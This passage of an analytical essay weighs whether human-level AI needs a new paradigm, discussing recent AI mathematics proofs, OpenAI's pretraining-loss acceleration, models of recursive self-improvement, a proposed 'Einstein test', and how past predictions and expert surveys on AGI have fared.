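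The proof is correct, but it is still unclear what kind of idea made it work. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The distinction matters to Benson-Tilsen's argument because a new type of mathematics would be the sort of concept he thinks LLMs can't create, whereas a new connection would resemble what Claude found in August. Experts may learn more, and sooner, from an October result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one has already been "unpacked by human experts".

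When experts have examined AI results closely, they have often found that the results built on human work. In a video quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that some examples Claude found had exploited work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, and that someone else had to reverse engineer the examples to discover this. A computer scientist who helped to write up another AI proof, about faster algorithms, recognised an approach she had devised. She and one of her doctoral students had each tried it on a few cases without success, but the model applied it to a case where it worked.

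This kind of discovery could still be enough to close the gap to human-level AI. If the missing method is a combination of published ideas, or an old proposal that someone abandoned too early, a system that keeps trying combinations might well find it. Sutton's algorithms and LeCun's representations have both been published. A method that depends on an entirely new concept would be harder to find, and the mathematical results don't yet show that AI can do it.

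The other limit is checking whether an idea works. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He is partly right about AI, because a laboratory can quickly measure a small model's loss, but not lasting skill at a job.

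### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

AI-led research should therefore affect loss first. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of how well its pretrained models predict a fixed sample of its own code that they hadn't seen in training. Log-perplexity, the measure used, is another name for loss. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the typical probability each implies for the correct next token.

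| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

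Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claims that its programming agent Codex has helped with insights about pretraining, and that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But AI does not seem to have started the acceleration, because loss began to fall faster in February, when agents probably still failed at more than three quarters of those tasks.

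gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power. When it fixed the problem, it could use both at once, and Brockman himself described the model of around March as two years of research coming together. This fits Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model. It also fits the longer trend. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if the model that scored 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year between them. That is about twice the earlier rate, a real improvement but far less than sevenfold.

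The measurement may exaggerate the change too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later progress look faster. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's whole shape is an artifact, but doubts it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against computing power. That would show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods, which anyone looking for signs of new ideas needs to know.

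Loss has been falling faster, but measured abilities have not changed as sharply. To explain this, METR offered the hypothesis on December 5 that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The largest recent advance would therefore hardly have appeared on OpenAI's loss curve, and the next one might not either.

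Public evidence of AI improving pretraining is on a much smaller scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model to a set loss on eight processors. METR (2026) counts four recent records credited to AI agents by April. The contest is relevant to real laboratories because one of its earlier contributions, the training method Muon, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. However, METR warns that the agents may already have seen the relevant ideas in their training data.

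### Faster research without a runaway loop

If AI helps to build better AI, which then does better research, progress could feed on itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that this loop is strong enough to run away. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that means. If each improvement leads to further improvements *r* times as large, one unit of outside progress eventually grows to

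total progress = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1

The loop sustains itself at r = 1. If it is 5 to 10 times too weak to do so, r is 0.1 to 0.2, and the loop adds only 11% to 25% to the original progress. Naam argues that returns diminish sharply, that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that ideas get harder to find. He admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

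Naam wrote in September, before both METR's report on Anthropic and OpenAI's record of its loss. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, responds to the METR report by breaking the loop into stages. Better models have produced far more research labour than he expected, and this labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments. He thinks that rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

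Even if Naam is right, AI could find a missing idea soon, because a single discovery doesn't require a runaway loop. If AI doubled the speed of the whole search now and never sped it up further, Alexander's 25% point would fall from three years to 18 months. The doubling has to apply to the search for new paradigms, however, and evidence about programming may not carry over, because writing an experiment faster helps only if the experiment is worth running. METR's *Notes*, for example, summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that Anthropic's researchers are probably more than twice as productive with programming agents, because they merge eight times as much code a day.

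Models are poor at judging which research proposals are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, guessing would typically score within about five points of 50%, so the best model did only a little better than guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse. Safety proposals are not designs for new learning algorithms, but Epoch's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas points to a similar weakness.

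Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals and chooses one by comparing them in pairs over three rounds. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, the best proposal wins about 22% of the time. It wins about 46% of the time with human judges, who are right in 77% of comparisons, and 12.5% of the time with random guesses. Accuracy matters most when one proper trial would occupy a data centre for months, as a new paradigm's first large training run would. When a test takes seconds, a system can try all eight proposals instead of choosing between them. For now, a sensible laboratory would let people choose the direction and have AI search within it, much as Alpöge did.

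### What the Einstein test would show

Hassabis has proposed a test of original ideas that would show whether AI could also choose the direction. Kanchwala reports that he calls it the Einstein test. A system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

By 1911 many of the pieces of general relativity existed. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had realised that a person in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so a new theory had a number to match. But nobody had the idea that mass curves space and time, and that falling objects follow the curves. A system taking the Einstein test would have to decide what to look for, whereas Alpöge and Claude only had to prove the Riemann hypothesis,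 which had been written down 167 years earlier.

Passing would therefore be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view that LLMs absorb concepts without being able to create them. But a single modern footnote in the training text could give away the answer, and so could a prompt that mentions curved space. Researchers should also test several other discoveries, since one success might be luck.

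A failure would be much harder to interpret. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so the test is much stricter than matching a capable adult. A system could also pass and still fall short of human-level AI, because it might be unable to remember a correction for a month or notice a cracked pump.

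A more recent discovery would better test how soon AI could find its own missing idea. Researchers could train a system on text written before 2017 and ask it to improve on the translation programs of that time. They would have far more text to work with and could check each proposal by training a small model. A system that came up with the transformer would have made an advance of the size from which Alexander counts his nine years.

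## How past predictions and expert surveys have fared

Alexander used the dates of earlier ideas to estimate how long a new one would take. Many people have also said whether a new idea was needed at all. Some expected effort to be enough when a method was missing, while others said a method was missing when the field already had it or would soon find it easily.

### Optimists in the 1950s and since

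In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1966 MIT began its Summer Vision Project. According to the online magazine Massive Science, MIT was rumoured to have given one undergraduate the job of making a computer see as people do.

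The chess and vision predictions failed for different reasons. Chess was mostly an engineering problem, though Simon and Newell's prediction was still off by 30 years. Claude Shannon had described the basic method, searching ahead through possible moves, in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. The 1966 summer project on vision could not have succeeded however hard people worked, because they lacked backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. It became widely known in 1986. Programs became good at recognising everyday objects in photographs only after 2012, when researchers used backpropagation to train a large neural network on more than a million labelled pictures.

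Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' forecasts looked like those of non-experts, and like forecasts that had already failed. People tended to place the date 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction, though the dataset was small. That habit has weakened. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses an easier definition of AGI than most, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven.

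The deep learning era has had its own overconfident optimists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Also in 2016, Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, suggested in a passage Marcus quotes in *Deep Learning* that AI could probably automate, immediately or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Ng was too optimistic about quick judgments. People can tell almost at once that a ball should not have passed through a wall, yet the video models tested on IntPhys 2 in 2025 and 2026 did only a little better than chance. He also did not foresee how well models would do at long tasks, some of which LLMs can finish even when they take a person a week.

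### Constantin on concepts

Sceptics have a mixed record too. In February 2017, the mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin argued in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* that reaching human-level AI within about a century would require a conceptual breakthrough. She did not think enlarging and gradually modifying existing deep learning would be enough.

She argued that to use a sentence such as "All men are mortal", a system needs a concept of what counts as a man. A network can group similar pictures, which gives it what she called a percept. A concept has to stay the same when the raw data changes, so that "man" means the same thing after a switch from a camera that takes 64-by-64-pixel pictures to one that takes 128-by-128. She suspected that people would have to understand, step by step, how concepts work before they could train a network to learn them. She thought getting intelligence by accident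 from very large networks was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from very large biological datasets.

Constantin was wrong on that narrower point. A model wrote the Riemann proof, which consists of millions of lines of formal logic full of "for all" and "there exists", without anyone first working out how concepts function. Researchers still can't fully explain how LLMs represent concepts. Benson-Tilsen would say that such models have absorbed concepts people had already created, but Constantin doubted that networks could acquire concepts at all by present methods.

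Constantin's main claim, that a breakthrough was missing, is harder to score because it depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Four months after her essay, Google researchers published the transformer. She had listed neural networks and backpropagation as major advances and particular network designs as minor ones, so by her standard the transformer was a minor advance. Much of what she thought required a breakthrough came from that advance and a great deal of scale. Khoja and Hiscott, however, call the pretrained transformer a paradigm shift, which would make her right that one was missing.

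MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (September 2017) observed that almost every recent advance in AI depended on backpropagation, a breakthrough then three decades old. Developers still use backpropagation to train today's models, so its age was a poor sign that it could produce no further advances.

### LeCun and the pushed table

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun made an unusually specific prediction about the limits of models trained only on text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He said that no text explains this, so such a model would never learn it, not even a hypothetical GPT-5000. Aschenbrenner later pointed out that GPT-4 reasoned about such situations easily in 2023. GPT-4 had more training than earlier models and had learned to follow instructions, but nobody had added a theory of how objects move,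 so the improvement in this case came mostly from scale.

LeCun seems to have chosen an example that people describe in words more often than he realised, for instance when they write about bumping a table and spilling the coffee. His broader concern about physical understanding has held up better. In the PhysVista tests, even the best recent model got slightly under half of the counterfactual questions right.

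In 2024 LeCun also predicted that compounding errors would require a major redesign, but models that still produce one token at a time have since learned to recover from many of their mistakes. His forecast for human-level AI is harder to test because few outcomes would contradict it. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in October 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

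### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

In 2022 Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander argued in public about whether scaling would be enough. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that it does at 90% and reported Alexander's figure as 60%. Even Alexander, who was defending scaling, thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not to be needed. They differed more over Marcus's preferred remedy, symbol manipulation, which Marcus gave an 80% chance of being necessary and Alexander gave 34%.

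If AGI turns out to need a paradigm shift, that will only weakly favor Marcus over Alexander, because Marcus gave that outcome just 1.5 times as much probability (0.9 versus 0.6). AGI without a paradigm shift would count heavily against Marcus, since Alexander considered it four times as likely as he did (0.4 versus 0.1).

But they would first have to agree on what counts as a shift. Marcus proposed counting any move from simply enlarging models to using an LLM as one component of a larger system, such as one with a memory it can read and write. By that definition, a harness that keeps notes may already qualify. Marcus foresaw this difficulty, writing that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic program, both camps would claim victory.

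Computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for tasks that a future GPT-10 would still fail if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting his mistake if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Nobody has built that system. Developers have since added instruction training, images, reinforcement learning and tools, so today's models don't meet his condition, however well they can answer questions about a novel.

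That same month, Marcus drew attention to another prediction. It came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, whose 442 authors had concluded that some weaknesses "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Four months later, Suzgun and colleagues took 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average human rater. They changed only the prompt, giving an existing OpenAI model a few examples with the working written out, and the model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. The prediction was right that some tasks needed more than scale, but the new approach only involved adding a few lines of text to the prompt.

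### Why the size of the idea matters

The prediction "scale will not be enough" can be true even if "a large idea is missing" is false, so the table scores five sceptical claims against each prediction separately. One of these claims is the expectation in the 2021 MATH paper that competition mathematics would need new algorithms.

| Claim that present methods would fail | What brought success | Was more than scale needed? | Was a large idea needed? |
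|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin on concepts (2017) | The transformer, then scale | Yes | Only if the transformer counts as large |
| The MATH paper on competition problems (2021) | Writing out the working, and better training | Yes | No |
| LeCun on the pushed table (2022) | Mostly scale | Hardly | No |
| The BIG-bench authors on their hardest tasks (2022) | Worked examples in the prompt | Yes | No |
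| LeCun on compounding errors (2024) | Reasoning training and feedback from tools | Yes | No |

The sceptics did well on the first question and badly on the second. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and these are well known partly because the sceptics lost. Less famous warnings have held up. Marcus also cites Andrey Kurenkov, then a Stanford doctoral student, who thought a paradigm shift was almost certain because GPT-3 had no external memory. Developers have since added external memory, but lasting memory is still among the weakest parts of any system.

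Both sides can cite reasoning models as evidence, since these models needed a new kind of training but kept the same network design. People who expected pretraining alone to be enough were wrong, as were those who thought such progress would require replacing the LLM.

If an ability needs only scale, a company can estimate the cost and build the data centre. If it needs a modest new method, nobody can set a date, but the field has been finding such methods every year or two, and a laboratory with many researchers and spare processors can expect to find or copy the next one. If it needs a large idea that nobody has had yet, the budget is a poor guide to when it will arrive. The people who tried to build machine vision in the 1960s would still have lacked backpropagation even with ten times the money.

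### What the surveys asked

Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford, studied the disagreement by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Most worked in machine learning or computer science, but she also interviewed philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She asked them, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do and whether image recognition shows that networks understand concepts. The experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. Her study, published in 2021, was designed to collect arguments, so it can't show how common any view was.

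She found five questions on which optimists and pessimists read the same evidence differently:

- whether networks form abstract representations
- how well they generalise
- whether they can build causal models of the world
- whether planning emerges from training in complex environments
- whether a system must learn by intervening in the world

One optimist expected progress to need "some ingenuity and good ideas", much more computing power and otherwise business as usual. Pessimists thought essential insights were missing and that past successes were weak evidence of future ones. The evidence has since shifted most towards the optimists on planning, as Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests, while causal models and learning by intervention remain open questions. Cremer recommended that pessimists set tasks that would change their minds and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.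 Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are close to what Cremer proposed, but solving them has so far led mainly to harder tests.

The survey that sceptics quote most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The headline mentions language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

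The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about, and AAAI says 31% chose robots and other embodied AI and just over 55% chose reasoning. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

More importantly, "scaling up current approaches" is a narrower idea than "engineering". Full-duplex speech, for example, required more than larger models, but it didn't require the discovery of a missing principle. A researcher who had foreseen this could have told AAAI that scaling was unlikely to be enough and still have called the gap an engineering problem. Hassabis, who expects one or two breakthroughs, and Altman, who expects many medium-sized ones, could have said the same. The 76% therefore includes both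 people who think the field needs a new foundation and people who think it needs a few more good ideas, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between them.

AAAI also asked what minimum share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure that share. In the Riemann proof, for example, a neural network found the steps and a symbolic program checked them, and one could argue for almost any percentage as the symbolic share.

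In October 2023, for the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 estimated when all occupations would be automated, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the first event should more or less bring about the second. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the 69-year difference, though they note that the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

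Even on a single question, the wording affected the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. They asked others for the probability at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and those answers implied a wait of 34 years. The standard was also much higher than matching one capable adult. The survey did not ask whether reaching it would take a new idea, so a respondent could have chosen 2047 because they thought a principle was missing or because they thought robots were expensive.

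Some expert forecasts can already be checked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was among the few tasks that respondents expected to take AI longest. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, for the chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%. These forecasts can be scored with −log *p*, the penalty used to train language models, where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. The first group's penalty is 0.21 and the second's is 1.20, nearly six times as large.

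LEAP also shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. The institute first reported that its experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. It corrected the report after critics objected, according to a reader's note in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert could have answered 23% because they thought rapid progress was 23% likely and expected everyone to recognise it, or because they were certain progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to exaggerate it.

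All these surveys took place before 2026, so no respondent had seen a model beat ARC-AGI-3 or help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Same evidence, different conclusions

Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that definitions explain much of the disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Their disagreement about whether AGI needs new ideas involves two questions, whether current trends will continue and whether those trends lead to general intelligence at all. A smooth curve of falling loss is evidence about the first question but provides little evidence about the second.

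The choice of measure can add to the disagreement. Suppose a model must get ten tokens right in a row to solve a problem. If its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of solving the problem goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A plot of solved problems stays near zero and then jumps, which looks like a new ability, while a plot of single-token accuracy shows steady progress. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that this explains many of the sudden abilities people reported in larger models.

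Sarma and colleagues compare the field to a science without what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, because its researchers don't share a standard for what counts as evidence. Suppose an AI system working at the instrument company used the right hospital form in week four because it had read its notes. Brockman would count that as memory, while Sutton would say the system had learned nothing. More data about the form would not settle their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar problems, but they admit that nobody can reliably tell real generalisation from clever use of similar examples.

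### What each side stands to gain

Companies that sell AI benefit when investors believe that human-level AI requires only more money and effort. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the companies' enormous spending as independent evidence, because the firms that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, and the spending and the forecasts seem to confirm each other. Fear of falling behind a rival could also explain the spending. Financial interests can affect measurements too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its own model's score.

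Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's AMI Labs and Sutskever's SSI have raised billions of dollars on the promise that research into other approaches will succeed. University researchers, who made up two thirds of AAAI's respondents, rarely have the computers to train a leading model, so their work matters more if progress depends on new ideas than if it depends on data centres. Marcus has argued for symbolic methods for three decades. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* acknowledges that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before. That experience can bias those researchers if they learn from it to dismiss every new objection.

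Even a neutral review may have conflicts of interest. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text of their review, while people directed and checked the work. They noticed no consistent slant but could not rule out blind spots that all the models share.

Experts' interests explain less of their disagreement than one might expect. Amodei and Hassabis both run leading laboratories, yet in January 2026 they disagreed by years about how close AGI was. LeCun was already criticising LLMs when his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them, so his view can't have come from his later stake in AMI Labs. Remarks that go against a speaker's interest deserve particular attention. Altman, whose company depends on investors' confidence, said that AGI still needed a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. Marcus, whose reputation rests on his support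 for symbolic AI, wrote that he could be right that a paradigm shift was needed but wrong about which one.
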